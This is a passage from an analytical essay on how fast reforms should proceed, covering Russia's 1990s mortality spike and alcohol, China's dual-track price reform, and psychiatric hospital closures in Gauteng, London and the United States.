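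Russia's death rate dropped abruptly in 1985, stayed low for the rest of the decade and then surged. On this account, many of the people who died in 1993 or 1994 were heavy drinkers who would have died in the 1980s without the anti-alcohol campaign. When alcohol became plentiful again, their postponed deaths added to those that would have happened in those years anyway. Part of the 40% rise would then be a return to the upward trend that death rates had followed since 1960. Someone who measured the rise from 1990 would attribute these postponed deaths to the reforms.

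To test this, Bhattacharya and colleagues assembled data on 77 Russian regions from 1970 to 2000 and fitted the model

death rate = region effect + year effect + β × drinking before the campaign,

where β takes a different value each year. The region effect captures lasting differences between regions, and the year effect captures whatever happened to the whole country at once. β shows how much a region's death rate departed from its usual level for each litre of pure alcohol that the average inhabitant drank per year in 1980–84. If the campaign saved lives, β should be negative while it lasted, because the heaviest-drinking regions had the most to gain. If it only postponed deaths, β should turn positive afterwards.

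β fell to −0.24 in 1988, returned to about zero by 1991–92 and rose to 0.34 in 1994 and 0.41 in 1995. People in the median region had drunk 14.38 litres a year, so the figure for 1994 implies 0.34 × 14.38 = 4.9 extra deaths per thousand people, or about 719,000 in the whole country.

| Year | Recorded deaths above the 1989 level | Extra deaths implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 224,000 | 99,000 |
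| 1993 | 546,000 | 467,000 |
| 1994 | 718,000 | 719,000 |
| 1995 | 620,000 | 860,000 |
| Total | 2,107,000 | 2,145,000 |

The totals match suspiciously well, because taken literally they leave no deaths for unemployment, poverty or anything else to explain. The model also accounts for less than half of the increase in 1992, the first year of the reforms, and for too many deaths in 1995. Its confidence intervals are wide, and multiplying β by 14.38 compares the median region with a hypothetical one where nobody drank. By the same method, the campaign prevented about 1.6 million deaths, although this total omits 1987. Postponed deaths alone are therefore unlikely to account for all 2.15 million later deaths.

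The pattern hardly changed when Bhattacharya and colleagues controlled for each region's income, employment and share of jobs in private manufacturing. Deaths from heart disease, alcohol poisoning and accidents rose most in the regions where people drank most before the campaign, while cancer deaths showed no such pattern. But the reforms could have produced much the same result by leading people to drink more, because such a shock would probably do most damage where heavy drinking was already common. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the campaign saved lives in the 1980s than that it only postponed those deaths to the 1990s.

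In their 2021 paper, Azarova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 18 eastern regions, which held about a fifth of Russia's population, and for the rest of the country. They concluded that the rebound appeared only in the east. However, they chose the eastern group partly because some of its regions had an unusually large influence on the result, and leaving out the most influential regions would weaken many findings. Even in the rest of Russia, β was positive in 1994 and 1995, when the death rate was near its peak.

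Their other objection is stronger. They compared regions by how much drinking actually fell, rather than by how much people drank before the campaign. Regions with larger falls had fewer deaths during the campaign, but they did not have significantly more deaths than other regions between 1992 and 2000. If the campaign had merely postponed deaths, those regions should have had the most postponed deaths later. Azarova and colleagues suggest that people in hard-drinking regions returned to their old habits once alcohol was available. That undermines the postponement explanation but still leaves alcohol as a major cause of the spike.

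### Drinking as a cause and as a channel

The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that Russians drank more because vodka had become much cheaper relative to other goods. Politicians who remembered the anger at Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign kept its price from rising as fast as other prices. When Azarova and colleagues repeated his regional analysis, a 10% increase in the amount of vodka that an average income could buy was associated with about a 1% increase in deaths among working-age men. Outside the eastern regions, the link was not statistically significant, while unemployment and poverty had large effects. The data begin in 1996, after the worst of the crisis. Higher vodka prices may also save fewer lives than hoped, because some drinkers switch to home-made spirits or to alcohol not meant for drinking.

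Vodka became cheap relative to other goods partly because the government held its price down while freeing most others during high inflation. This is another case of a missing complement. The state was also losing control of the quality of alcohol. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite official figures showing that inspectors rejected 5.6% of alcoholic drinks as substandard in 1991 and 30.4% in 1994. Solving these problems didn't require a slower reform. The government could have freed the price of bread overnight and still raised the tax on vodka in line with inflation.

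Job losses may also have killed people by leading them to drink. Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues (2024), in *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns*, used the same survey of relatives in 30 towns. Men who had lost their jobs had nearly six times the odds of regularly drinking unofficially produced alcohol as men in work, and four times the odds of regularly drinking substitutes such as aftershave. Heavy drinkers are more likely to lose their jobs, so drinking may also have caused some of the job losses.

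Hazardous drinking was not clearly more common in the fast single-industry towns than in the slow ones, as it should have been if fast privatisation killed mainly through drink. Compared with the study's reference group, men in the fast towns had 1.8 times the odds of regularly drinking home-made alcohol, and men in the slow towns had 2.3 times the odds. In towns with several industries, fast privatisation was associated with more hazardous drinking, but that comparison included four fast towns and only one slow one. In the 2017 study, adjusting for drinking, smoking, marital status and poverty reduced the excess in men's death rates only from 17% to 13%. Both studies recorded many people's drinking habits long after the 1990s, so they may understate the role of alcohol at the time.

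The alcohol and privatisation explanations are compatible. The campaign ended both in towns that privatised quickly and in those that privatised slowly, and the researchers had matched the towns on deaths from alcohol poisoning. The return of cheap alcohol can therefore explain a rise in deaths that all the towns shared, but it does not explain the gap between fast and slow towns well.

### Fast and slow countries

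According to the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality*, *The Economist* objected to the 2009 study on the grounds that countries such as Poland had gone through shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths. Poland is good evidence against the idea that freeing prices quickly is deadly in itself, but not against the claim about mass privatisation, because it privatised its state firms slowly. The Czech Republic is harder for Stuckler and colleagues to explain, because it gave away much of its industry through vouchers in the early 1990s and its death rate did not follow Russia's.

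Poland and the Czech Republic had no anti-alcohol campaign like Gorbachev's, but Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova did. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that deaths in these six countries, taken as a group, fell in the late 1980s and surged in the early 1990s, as they did in Russia. The pattern was weaker in the Soviet republics with large Muslim populations, where people drank less. The six countries reformed at very different speeds, with Estonia among the fastest and Belarus among the slowest, although their average can hide large differences between them.

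Hungary fits neither theory well. It had no such campaign and reformed gradually, yet the death rate of Hungarians aged 35 to 39 was 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988.

Countries that reformed quickly tend to do better in comparisons of economic and political results. *The Speed of Large-Scale Transformation of Political and Economic Institutions* (Šimić Banović, Basarac Sertić and Vučković, 2018) cites the economist Oleh Havrylyshyn, who found that after 15 years the fast reformers had better institutions, stronger economies and less inequality than the slow ones. The paper also compares eleven EU members. The fast reformers among them scored higher on democracy and market institutions between 2006 and 2016, although their income per head was lower than that of the gradual reformers until about 2008.

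None of these results is about deaths, and the way researchers group the countries can make fast reform look more successful than it was. Havrylyshyn's classification separates countries that sustained a "big bang", such as Poland and Estonia, from countries that started one and aborted it, such as Russia and Albania. Governments are more likely to abandon a reform that is going badly, so the sustained group contains few of the failures. A government choosing fast reform cannot know which group it will end up in.

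The economist Vladimir Popov thinks speed was secondary. In a passage that Šimić Banović and colleagues quote, he attributes at least 90% of the story to whether state institutions stayed strong, as they did in places as different as Estonia, China, Uzbekistan and Belarus. This fits the Russian crisis, in which inspectors could not keep bad alcohol off the market and town governments could not afford to take over company clinics. But the speed of privatisation may itself have weakened the institutions that could have protected people. Azarova and colleagues cite research in which firms that went through mass privatisation paid less tax and the states that carried it out performed worse.

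### How much of the spike speed explains

The best evidence that the speed of privatisation caused deaths comes from single-industry towns, where death rates among working-age men were 13% to 21% higher if the main factory left state ownership within two years. This effect can explain only part of the national spike. In 1994 the death rate of Russian men aged 35 to 44 was 174% of its 1989 level. If all of them had lived in towns that privatised this fast, slower privatisation would have lowered that figure to 149% (174% divided by 1.17, the main estimate for men), removing about a third of the rise. The true share is probably much smaller, because most men lived elsewhere. Alcohol probably accounts for more of the spike than fast privatisation does, though it is unclear how much of the drinking would have happened without the reforms.

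A slower sale may also not have been enough to protect the factory towns. Their residents could lose wages, clinics and nurseries at the same time, and extra years help only if someone uses them to build replacements. A town with unemployment benefits and a publicly funded clinic might have coped better with a sale spread over two years than a town with neither would have with one spread over ten. But in 1992 most Russian town governments had no money for these, and keeping the factory in state hands was one of the few protections available.

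## China's two-price reform

China freed its prices over more than a decade, while Russia freed most of its prices in a single day. For much of that time, the same goods sold at two prices in China, under what economists call the dual-track system. A steel mill had to deliver a planned quantity at a low price set by the state, but it could sell anything extra to whoever paid most. Output fell steeply in Russia and grew in China, where GDP rose by about 9% a year in the last 22 years of the twentieth century, according to Qian (2002).

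Under central planning, Chinese farmers had to sell the state a quota of grain at a low price, and the state resold it cheaply to city residents who had ration coupons. Between 1979 and 1983, nearly all villages divided their collective fields among households. Each household still owed its share of the quota but could eat, store or sell the rest. Farmers therefore had a reason to grow more, and city residents kept their rations.

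In industry, the second track began when the government let factories sell some of their surplus themselves. At first they could charge no more than 20% above the planned price, but the government removed that limit in early 1985. A factory still received planned coal and steel at planned prices and still owed its planned output. To make more, it bought extra materials on the market and sold the extra goods there.

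Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, the economists who did most to explain the system, give these figures for grain and coal, in millions of tonnes:

| | Planned deliveries | Rest of output | Planned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain, 1978 | 48 | 257 | 16% |
| Grain, 1988 | 51 | 344 | 13% |
| Coal, 1981 | 329 | 293 | 53% |
| Coal, 1989 | 427 | 628 | 40% |

Farming families ate much of the remaining grain themselves, so the market was smaller than the third column suggests. For steel, the planned share fell from about half in 1981 to 30% in 1990. In all three cases, the planned share fell mainly because output outside the plan grew, and the government hardly had to cut the plan. By 1986, about 30% of China's industrial and agricultural output sold at market prices and less than half at fixed state prices. The rest sold at "floating" prices, which could move within limits.

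### Freeing prices without losers

In *Reform without Losers* (2000), Lau, Qian and Roland argued that a dual-track system can free prices without making anyone worse off. Everyone keeps the purchases and sales they had under the plan, at the same prices, and any further trade is voluntary.

Suppose buyers' demand for a good is P = 100 − Q and sellers' supply is P = Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity. Under the plan, 30 units sell at a price of 20 to the buyers who value them most, at 70 to 100 each. The 30 cheapest units cost 0 to 30 each to make, so sellers lose money on the ten costliest of these and would not deliver them voluntarily. In a free market, 50 units would sell at a price of 50.

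With two tracks, the 30 planned units still sell at 20, and another 20 units sell at 50. These extra units are worth between 50 and 70 to their buyers and cost between 30 and 50 to make, so buyers gain ½ × 20 × 20 = 200 in total, and sellers gain the same. The table shows the total gains to buyers (value minus price) and sellers (price minus cost) under each system.

| System | Buyers | Sellers | Total |
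|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 1,950 | 150 | 2,100 |
| Two tracks | 2,150 | 350 | 2,500 |
| All prices freed at once | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Freeing all prices at once produces the same total, but buyers lose 700 compared with the plan and sellers gain 1,100. The split differs because buyers now pay 30 more for each of the 30 planned units, which transfers 900 from them to the sellers. If the buyers are city families and the good is grain, that transfer could leave some of them hungry even though the country as a whole is richer.

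The total is the same because a seller deciding whether to make one more unit considers only the price of that unit, which is 50 either way. Roland writes in his review of the transition that the market track provides the same price information as full liberalisation would.

The result depends on the government enforcing planned deliveries and not raising them. Suppose it sees that sellers can make 50 units and raises the quota from 30 to 40. Sellers then receive 20 instead of 50 for each of ten more units, a loss of 300, which leaves them 100 worse off than before the reform. If they expect this, they will hide their capacity and produce less, which economists call the ratchet effect. Roland wrote in 2001 that economists still needed to explain how the dual-track system could avoid it. China's grain quota barely changed, but planned coal deliveries rose by 30% in eight years. That would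 break the condition if existing mines had to supply the extra coal, but not if new state-funded mines supplied it.

Inflation can also break the condition. If all other prices double while the planned price stays at 20, the money sellers receive under the plan buys half as much as before. Planners may also send goods to buyers who don't value them most. A factory that values its planned unit at 40 should be free to resell it for 50 to someone who values it at 60, since both would gain. Without resale, the system can still avoid making anyone worse off, but the total gain will be smaller.

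### Keeping output from falling

The example assumes that a free market would work well from the first day because many sellers would compete. But socialist industry often had one supplier for each product. Suppose a single mill makes steel at no cost, and a single factory turns it into tools, with steel as its only cost. Demand for the tools is again P = 100 − Q. A company that owned both would sell 50 tools at 50 each. If they are separate firms, each seeking its own profit, the mill charges 50 for the steel in each tool, and the factory adds a mark-up and sells only 25 tools at 75 each. With more firms in the chain, output would fall further.

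Li (1999), in *A Tale of Two Reforms*, uses this mechanism to explain why freeing all prices at once can reduce output at first while China's method raises it. If the mill and the factory must still deliver what the plan required, output cannot fall below that quantity, and any production for the market adds to it. Planned deliveries also prevent another danger that Roland describes, in which one supplier may leave a production chain for a customer who pays slightly more, and every firm further along the chain stops work for lack of a part.

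These models explain how the dual-track system could have prevented the fall in output that followed liberalisation in Russia and Eastern Europe. China differed from Russia in many other ways, so the models don't show how much of the difference between the countries was due to the dual-track system.

### When planned deliveries are not enforced

Sellers have a reason to evade the plan whenever the market pays more. In *The Transition to a Market Economy*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) analysed a partial reform in which producers may sell to private firms at free prices while state firms still pay state prices. They had in mind the Soviet reforms that began in 1988 and China's earlier ones. Under such a reform, subsidised materials can go to private firms even when state firms value them more.

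In the example, suppose the 30 planned buyers are state firms that may pay no more than 20, and the other buyers are private firms that may pay any price. If nobody enforces the plan, private firms buy 35 units at 35 each, and the state firms get none. Output rises from 30 units to 35, but the total gain falls from 2,100 to 1,225 because the goods go to firms that value them less. Freeing the sellers would not cause this harm if the state firms could pay the market price or if the planned deliveries were enforced.

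China had a similar problem with grain. In 1985, the government replaced compulsory quotas with supposedly voluntary purchase contracts. The harvest fell by about 7% that year, market prices rose well above the contract price, and local officials began forcing farmers to sign. When sales are voluntary, a planned track lasts only while sellers find the planned price attractive.

Lin, Cai and Li, in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, cite China's rapid growth as evidence against the view that partial reform defeats itself. The growth shows that diversion didn't ruin the economy. But Murphy and colleagues claimed only that diversion can do serious damage where deliveries are not enforced. China enforced many deliveries, so its growth doesn't contradict them. Lin and colleagues also report that cycles of boom and bust became more severe.

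### Profiting from the gap

In January 1986, steel rod in Guangzhou had a planned price of 752 yuan a tonne and a market price of 1,750. Anyone who obtained a tonne at the planned price and sold it on the market made nearly 1,000 yuan, when the average urban worker earned about 1,300 yuan a year. For cement, the gap was only 7%. The best opportunities went to officials who allocated scarce goods and to people who knew them. The Chinese public called the practice *guandao*, or official profiteering.

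In *Chinese Transition Paths*, Bramall argues that Lau, Qian and Roland ignored this. He says that trading between the two prices created a class of people who grew rich without producing anything, and that much of China's inequality, especially in wealth, began there. His objection only partly answers their result. If a factory resells its own planned steel, it becomes richer and nobody loses compared with the old plan, although the gap between rich and poor may widen. If an official diverts 10 of the 30 planned units in the example and sells them at 50, he makes 300. The buyers who should have received those units must then pay the market price and lose 300. The total gain is the same in both cases, but in the second some people are worse off than under the old plan.

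There are no figures on how much of the profiteering was of each kind. Roland cites research by Jonathan Morduch and Terry Sicular, who found that officials' profits rose with the pace of reform while the wider population also benefited. Profiteering is a state risk because it lasts as long as the price gap does. It also creates early winners, like those Hellman described, who want to keep the gap open.

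### The attempt to free prices in 1988

By 1988, China's leaders wanted to end the dual-track system. Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader, called for quick price reform, and in August the Communist Party's leadership approved in principle a plan to free most prices over about five years. When the news came out, people rushed to withdraw their savings and buy goods they could store, from salt and matches to refrigerators. Within weeks the government postponed the plan. It also tightened credit and linked the interest on long-term deposits to inflation.

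FEPS's *Armchair Economics Defeated*, a review of Isabella Weber's book *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), attributes part of the inflation to the announcement itself, because people who expected planned prices to end bought goods early. Consumer prices rose by almost 19% in 1988, while a one-year bank deposit paid about 7%. Money in the bank was losing about a tenth of its value a year, so buying a second refrigerator was a sensible way for a family to protect its savings.

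Lau, Qian and Roland's basic argument leaves out such purchases because it covers trades in only one period. *Dual Track Reforms* (2005) examines what happens to the no-losers result when people can shift their trades over time. The trouble in 1988 also came from how the system was supposed to end. In the example, abolishing the planned track would still transfer 900 from buyers to sellers, as freeing all prices at the start would have, unless the government compensated the buyers or waited until the two prices were closer together.

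The episode is weak evidence about what rapid liberalisation would have done to China. The government abandoned the plan before carrying out most of it, and the five-year timetable was slow compared with Russia's. Prices had also been rising before the announcement, after several years of generous lending. But the episode shows fairly clearly that announcing the end of price controls during high inflation can start a panic.

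Inflation, anger at official profiteering and demands for political reform all contributed to the protests of spring 1989. The army suppressed the protests in June, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. The leaders who ordered the killing bear most of the responsibility, but a history of the dual-track system that counts only economic growth leaves out a serious part of what happened while it was in force.

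Tight credit in 1989–91 reduced demand and brought many market prices closer to the planned ones. The government then freed most of the remaining prices in 1992 and 1993. The panic of 1988 did not recur, partly because ending the planned track now changed prices much less. Inflation returned with another credit boom and reached 24% in 1994.

### The method, the countryside and the state

Weber gives much of the credit to the method and the people who defended it. As *The Nation's China Between Communism and Capitalism* summarises her account, Premier Zhao Ziyang and a circle of young reformers interested in the countryside pushed for the dual-track system and so kept China from the fate of other formerly socialist countries. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2021), Weber also traces China's "experimental gradualism" to much older ideas, including the *Guanzi*, a classical Chinese text with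 advice on managing prices, and the methods communist officials used to run local economies before they won national power.

Bikales's (2021) *Review of Isabella M. Weber, How China Escaped Shock Therapy* praises the detail of Weber's research but calls the book's argument fundamentally flawed and likely to mislead readers who don't already know the debates. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a history of how officials chose a policy can't establish that the policy caused China's growth.

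Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that the structure of China's economy mattered more than its method of reform. When the reforms began, about 70% of Chinese workers were in farming and fewer than one in five worked for the state. New firms could grow by hiring underemployed farmers, without taking workers from old firms. In the Soviet Union, where almost everyone worked for the state, new firms could grow only if old ones shrank. This helps to explain why China could go so long without shrinking its state factories. State firms shed tens of millions of workers from the mid-1990s, by which time the private economy was much larger.

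China's rural reforms were also fast. Nearly all villages switched from collective to household farming within about four years, and harvests and incomes rose quickly. Roland counts this as a success for gradualism because the government began with a popular reform and built support for harder ones. The rural reforms are a good example of sequencing, but they don't show that each reform has to be slow.

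Like China, Vietnam was poor and largely rural, with a communist government firmly in control, but it freed most prices almost at once in 1989, and its output kept growing. This suggests that a rural economy and an intact state can allow a country to free prices quickly without output falling. However, Vietnam had already had two prices for many goods for most of the 1980s, so its firms had some experience of markets.

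China needed an intact state to make farmers and factories deliver goods at a loss. Local governments kept a share of the extra tax revenue, which gave local officials a reason to help new businesses. Townships and villages set up thousands of firms of their own, which Roland says nobody had predicted. Roland argues that a democracy might also have accepted the reform's early stages, since they benefited most people and hurt few, though critics often say that only a dictatorship could have managed such a reform. He adds that China's lack of democracy made private property harder to protect.

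He also thinks Eastern Europe could have used a dual-track system for trade between socialist countries, keeping old deliveries at old prices while new trade developed. Instead, Poland and Czechoslovakia insisted in early 1990 on freedom to export elsewhere, the Soviet Union demanded world prices in hard currency from 1991, and the trade collapsed. Governments that wanted to leave the Soviet bloc had little interest in preserving their ties to it, even though continuing the trade made economic sense.

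By the end of 1991, Russia's government had lost much of its authority and could hardly force factories to deliver goods for a fraction of their market price. Roland and Thierry Verdier have argued that a dual-track system could have helped prevent that collapse of authority, but it would have had to start several years earlier, while Moscow could still enforce its orders. Had it started in January 1992, planned goods would more likely have gone to whoever paid most, as Murphy and colleagues described.

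## Moving psychiatric patients out of hospitals

China let a market grow alongside its planned economy before abolishing the plan. Governments that close psychiatric hospitals must also decide whether to build the replacement first, and their patients are much less able than most people to look after themselves if it isn't ready. From the 1950s onwards, many countries set out to move people with severe mental illness out of long-stay hospitals, where some had lived for decades, and into ordinary housing with nurses and clinics nearby. Reformers call this deinstitutionalisation. They wanted to end the neglect and loss of freedom common in the old asylums, and new drugs allowed more patients to live outside. Governments also hoped to save money.

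Besides treatment, a long-stay hospital provides meals, heating, clothes, company, and staff who know, for example, that a man who cannot speak has epilepsy. A manager can close a bed in a day, but finding houses, training staff and passing on that knowledge can take years. If the bed closes first, the patient has to live without this support in the meantime. The order of these steps therefore matters more than their speed, and the usual rule is to build the replacement services before closing the old ones.

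Following the rule means paying for both systems for a while. If a hospital uses up the whole mental health budget, its replacement can be delayed indefinitely.

### The Life Esidimeni transfers

South Africa adopted the rule in its national mental health policy for 2013–2020, under which community services would be "developed before further downscaling of psychiatric hospitals can proceed". The government of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, broke the rule within three years.

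For more than 30 years, the province had paid a private company, Life Esidimeni, to provide long-term care for psychiatric patients. Many had severe intellectual disabilities, dementia, schizophrenia or epilepsy, often more than one of these. The legal basis for their stay was that they could not make their own decisions about treatment. The company provided 24-hour nursing for about 320 rand per patient per day.

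On 29 September 2015, the head of the provincial health department, Tiego Selebano, signed a notice ending the contract in six months. Officials said that national policy required the move, that the Auditor-General had objected to the contract's length, and that the department had to save money. The province's finance minister found no such objection in the Auditor-General's letters, and consultants hired by the department had judged the contract good value. In *Award*, the 2018 decision on what the state owed the victims and their families, Moseneke concluded that the officials had given false reasons to hide the real ones.

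Makgoba, the Health Ombud, who investigates complaints about health care, estimates in *The Report into the Circumstances Surrounding the Deaths of Mentally Ill Patients* that about 160 patients left Life Esidimeni in the year to March 2016, or 13 a month. The department then extended its deadline to the end of June and moved an estimated 1,371 patients in three months, or 457 a month. Life Esidimeni counted 817 transfers in May alone.

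The department first planned to renovate unused hospital wings, but it dropped most of this plan because of the cost. It sent most patients to 27 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) instead. Some had years of experience, while others had existed for about a month. Officials had invited people to meetings and presented the project as a business opportunity, and some families moved out of their homes to make room for patients. One organisation had planned to care for orphans, and another, Precious Angels, had experience only with disabled children.

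An organisation was supposed to pass an inspection before it was licensed to receive patients. But the official who supervised the inspections told the arbitration that there were no assessment reports and that the licensing was knowingly fraudulent. She had warned Makgabo Manamela, the province's director of mental health, that the organisations didn't meet the requirements. Manamela cited instructions "from above" and signed the licences anyway, without legal authority to do so. One organisation received a licence for 150 beds before it had a building. The people who controlled licensing also had to meet the deadline for moving patients, and they put the deadline ahead of the requirements.

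Patients arrived with short summaries in place of their full medical records, and some organisations said they received no records at all. Life Esidimeni supplied seven to 28 days of medicine. Officials expected local clinics to provide more, but according to the project's manager, only psychiatric hospitals could prescribe what many of these patients needed. The province paid the organisations about 112 rand per patient per day, and the first payments came three or four months late. Staff bought food with their own money or went without. Relatives described patients so hungry they ate bananas without peeling them. It was winter, and some homes had no hot water and too few blankets.

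### The warnings

Psychiatrists in the province wrote to the department twice, saying some of these patients could not live in the community and that services outside hospital were badly inadequate. The department did not answer. Life Esidimeni's staff thought a safe transfer would take at least five years. The project manager and Selebano came to favour buying one of the company's sites and spreading the transfers over a year. Selebano said the money was available, but his political superior, the provincial health minister Qedani Mahlangu, disputed this. Staff told the Ombud they were afraid to challenge their superiors.

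The national health department's most senior official at first persuaded lawyers for the families and campaigners not to seek a court order, because Selebano had assured her that a plan was ready. She told the Ombud that she regretted it. In March 2016 the South African Depression and Anxiety Group asked the High Court to stop the transfers, and lost. The department had promised the court that patients' health would not suffer.

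On 2 June the same group wrote to Selebano that some of the organisations were "little more than empty houses filled with beds", and that patients were relapsing and dying. He replied that his colleagues would deal with it, but the transfers continued. Hundreds of patients had yet to move, so a pause even at this stage would have protected many of them.

### The deaths

Makgoba's team counted three deaths in May, 13 in June, 28 in July, 24 in August and nine in the first part of September. On 13 September, when 77 patients had died, Mahlangu told the provincial legislature that the number was 36. By the end of 2016 the Ombud had confirmed 94 deaths, and by the 2018 award the agreed figure was 144. Another 1,418 people had survived, and the state did not know where 44 of them were.

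These counts include everyone who died, and some frail patients would have died without the move. The Ombud's report allows a rough estimate of the excess deaths. Inspectors found 73 deaths between April and October 2016 among patients placed with the NGOs and at a state care centre in Cullinan, which together had received 1,180 people by the department's count. Life Esidimeni, with about 2,200 patients, had recorded 78 deaths in the same months of 2014 and 54 in 2015. At those rates, between 29 and 42 of the 1,180 would have died without the move, so roughly twice as many died as expected. The true effect was probably larger, because most patients spent only part of the seven months at the new places and many of the sickest had gone to hospitals. But the 73 may include a few people who had not come from Life Esidimeni.

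The best evidence about the cause comes from comparing the places where patients went:

| Destination | Patients from Life Esidimeni | Deaths among them | Share who died | Cost per patient per day (rand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hospitals and care centre | 359 | 4 | 1.1% | 1,386–1,960 |
| NGOs | 1,039 | 77 | 7.4% | about 112 |

Patients moved from Life Esidimeni to NGOs died at about seven times the rate of those moved to hospitals, even though both groups left in the same rush and doctors had sent the sicker patients to the hospitals. The exact ratio is uncertain because officials moved many patients several times and kept poor records. But a gap this large suggests that the rush was deadly mainly because of where patients were sent. Eleven of the 27 NGOs had no deaths. Inspectors noticed that these NGOs tended to have accepted few patients, to have money from other sources, and to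 have cared for sick people before.

An expert panel examined the files of 38 patients who had died and could identify the immediate cause of death in only 21. Pneumonia was the most common, followed by uncontrolled seizures. These causes suggest cold, crowded rooms and missing epilepsy medicine. The panel judged that only about a third of the 38 had been fit to move, and only to a place with good nursing.

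A slower timetable would have given the organisations time to hire nurses and let officials learn from the first deaths. But the organisations would still have received only 112 rand a day per patient, which was not enough to look after someone with dementia and epilepsy. The transfers probably didn't save money overall. At the average daily costs in the Ombud's report, the 1,397 patients whose destinations the department recorded would have cost about 447,000 rand a day at Life Esidimeni. Their new places cost about 707,000 rand a day, because the state institutions that took 358 of them were so expensive. The real increase may have been smaller, since a hospital's average cost includes buildings and staff it would have paid for anyway.

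After the Ombud's report, the province moved surviving patients back to Life Esidimeni and other suitable facilities. This was possible only because Life Esidimeni still had the buildings and staff. SAnews' *Life Esidimeni victims' families awarded R1.2m* (2018) reported that Moseneke ordered the government to pay 1.2 million rand for each claim, most of it for violations of constitutional rights.

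Individual responsibility has been harder to establish. In the arbitration, the state accepted that its employees had caused the deaths unlawfully and negligently. The later inquest had to connect particular deaths to the conduct of particular people. It covered 141 of the 144 deaths, according to The Outlier's *Rushed and chaotic* (2024). Teffo (2024), in *The Life Esidimeni Inquest*, found that Mahlangu and Manamela had negligently caused nine deaths. SECTION27 (2024), the law centre that represented many of the families, reported that the judge said Mahlangu had ended the contract despite expert advice and warnings. On the day of the judgment, prosecutors said they would study it before deciding whether to bring charges, according to Politicsweb's *Life Esidimeni inquest judgment noted* (2024).

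### Two London hospitals

In 1983, the regional health authority for north-east London decided to close two large Victorian asylums, Friern and Claybury, within about ten years. Friern closed in 1993 and Claybury a few years later. The authority transferred money along with the patients, most of whom moved in small groups to staffed houses.

The psychiatrist Julian Leff led a team that followed patients who had been in hospital for more than a year and did not have dementia. Researchers interviewed them before they left, and again one and five years later, about their symptoms, everyday skills, friends and wishes. In the early years, they could also compare patients who left with similar patients who had not yet left, but only because the closure was gradual.

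The five-year results cover 670 patients. Their death rate was similar to that of comparable psychiatric patients elsewhere, and few had been in trouble with the law. In the first year after discharge, only about 1% were lost to the study and presumed homeless. After five years, about nine in ten survivors were living outside hospital, many still in the house they had first moved to.

The patients' psychiatric symptoms hardly changed after they left the hospital, which is evidence against the idea that the asylum had made them ill. But they had more freedom, learned to cook and shop, and made friends, and most wanted to stay in their new homes. Health economists who worked with the team found that the new services cost about as much as the hospitals.

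The study did not randomly assign patients to leave or stay, and the least disabled tended to leave first, which makes the early results look too good. The 670 also exclude around 70 people who went to special units because their behaviour was too difficult for ordinary houses. About a third of those who left went back into hospital at least once, so the community services still needed hospital beds. Planners had allowed for too few.

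London was wealthier and had better clinics, so comparing it with Gauteng does not isolate the effect of pace. The comparison does show that moving long-stay patients does not have to kill them. Gauteng transferred more people in May 2016 than Leff's team followed across the whole programme. If London had moved its patients that quickly, most of the houses for them would not yet have existed.

### The United States

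American state and county psychiatric hospitals held about 559,000 patients in 1955. By the mid-1990s they held just over 70,000, although the country's population had grown by more than half. At the 1955 rate per capita, they would have held nearly 900,000.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy signed a law to fund community mental health centres across the country. Planners wanted at least 1,500, but the government funded roughly half that number. Many of the centres that opened spent much of their time on people with milder problems, who were easier to help than long-term patients leaving asylums.

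The hospitals emptied anyway, partly because of how the federal and state governments split the cost of care. Medicaid, the health programme for poor people that began in 1965, did not pay for most adults under 65 in psychiatric hospitals, but it helped pay for nursing homes. A state could cut its spending by discharging an elderly patient to a nursing home, where the federal government shared the cost, so many people moved from one institution to another. Nothing required a state to open a clinic before it closed a ward, and in 1981 Congress replaced direct federal funding for community mental health centres with smaller grants to the states.

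American prison and jail populations grew rapidly from the 1970s, and they now include many people with severe mental illness. In *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth in the U.S. Incarceration Rate* (2013), Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll tested whether patients had simply gone from hospital to prison. They used census data to see whether imprisonment rose more in the states and the sex, race and age groups where the number of people in mental hospitals fell more.

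They found no sign of a shift from hospitals to prisons between 1950 and 1980, when most of the beds disappeared. They did find one between 1980 and 2000, strongest among white men, and attributed 4–7% of the growth in incarceration to it. State and federal prisons alone gained about a million inmates over those twenty years, so 4–7% of that growth would be 40,000 to 70,000 people. That is a lot of people, but the estimate still leaves over 90% of the growth to other causes, such as longer sentences. The estimate is also imprecise, because state averages can only roughly separate the effect of lost beds from the effects of changes in policing and drug laws during the same years.

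Studies that follow discharged patients are more reassuring. *Deinstitutionalised patients, homelessness and imprisonment*, by Petr Winkler and colleagues (2016), reviewed studies of 23 groups of long-stay patients discharged as part of these reforms. Most of the studies reported no cases of homelessness or imprisonment. Such studies may miss some cases, because people sleeping on the street are hard to find for interviews, and researchers are more likely to be present at well-planned closures than at chaotic ones. Still, they would have to miss a great many cases to reverse this result.

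The two sets of findings concern different people. Long-stay patients were often middle-aged or old when they left, withdrawn rather than disruptive, and known to the staff who arranged their new homes. People who fell ill after the beds had closed were young, and many never had a long hospital stay. They might see a doctor in a crisis, spend a week on a ward and leave with a prescription. No discharge team found them a home, because they were not leaving a long stay. Young men are also much more likely than elderly patients to use illegal drugs and to be arrested.

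Suppose a state closes 1,000 psychiatric beds and finds a good home for every patient, so that none of them goes to prison. Over the next twenty years, 3,000 younger people develop illnesses that would once have put them in those beds, and 5% of them end up in prison. It would then be correct both that no discharged patient was imprisoned, as a study of those patients would find, and that there were 150 extra prisoners, as a comparison of bed and prison numbers would find.

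A government that builds the replacement first can therefore still build too little. The houses that replaced Friern and Claybury had room for the people who were leaving, but a hospital also admits new patients every year, and its replacement must have places for them long after the old residents have moved out.

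## Sweden's one-night change to driving on the right

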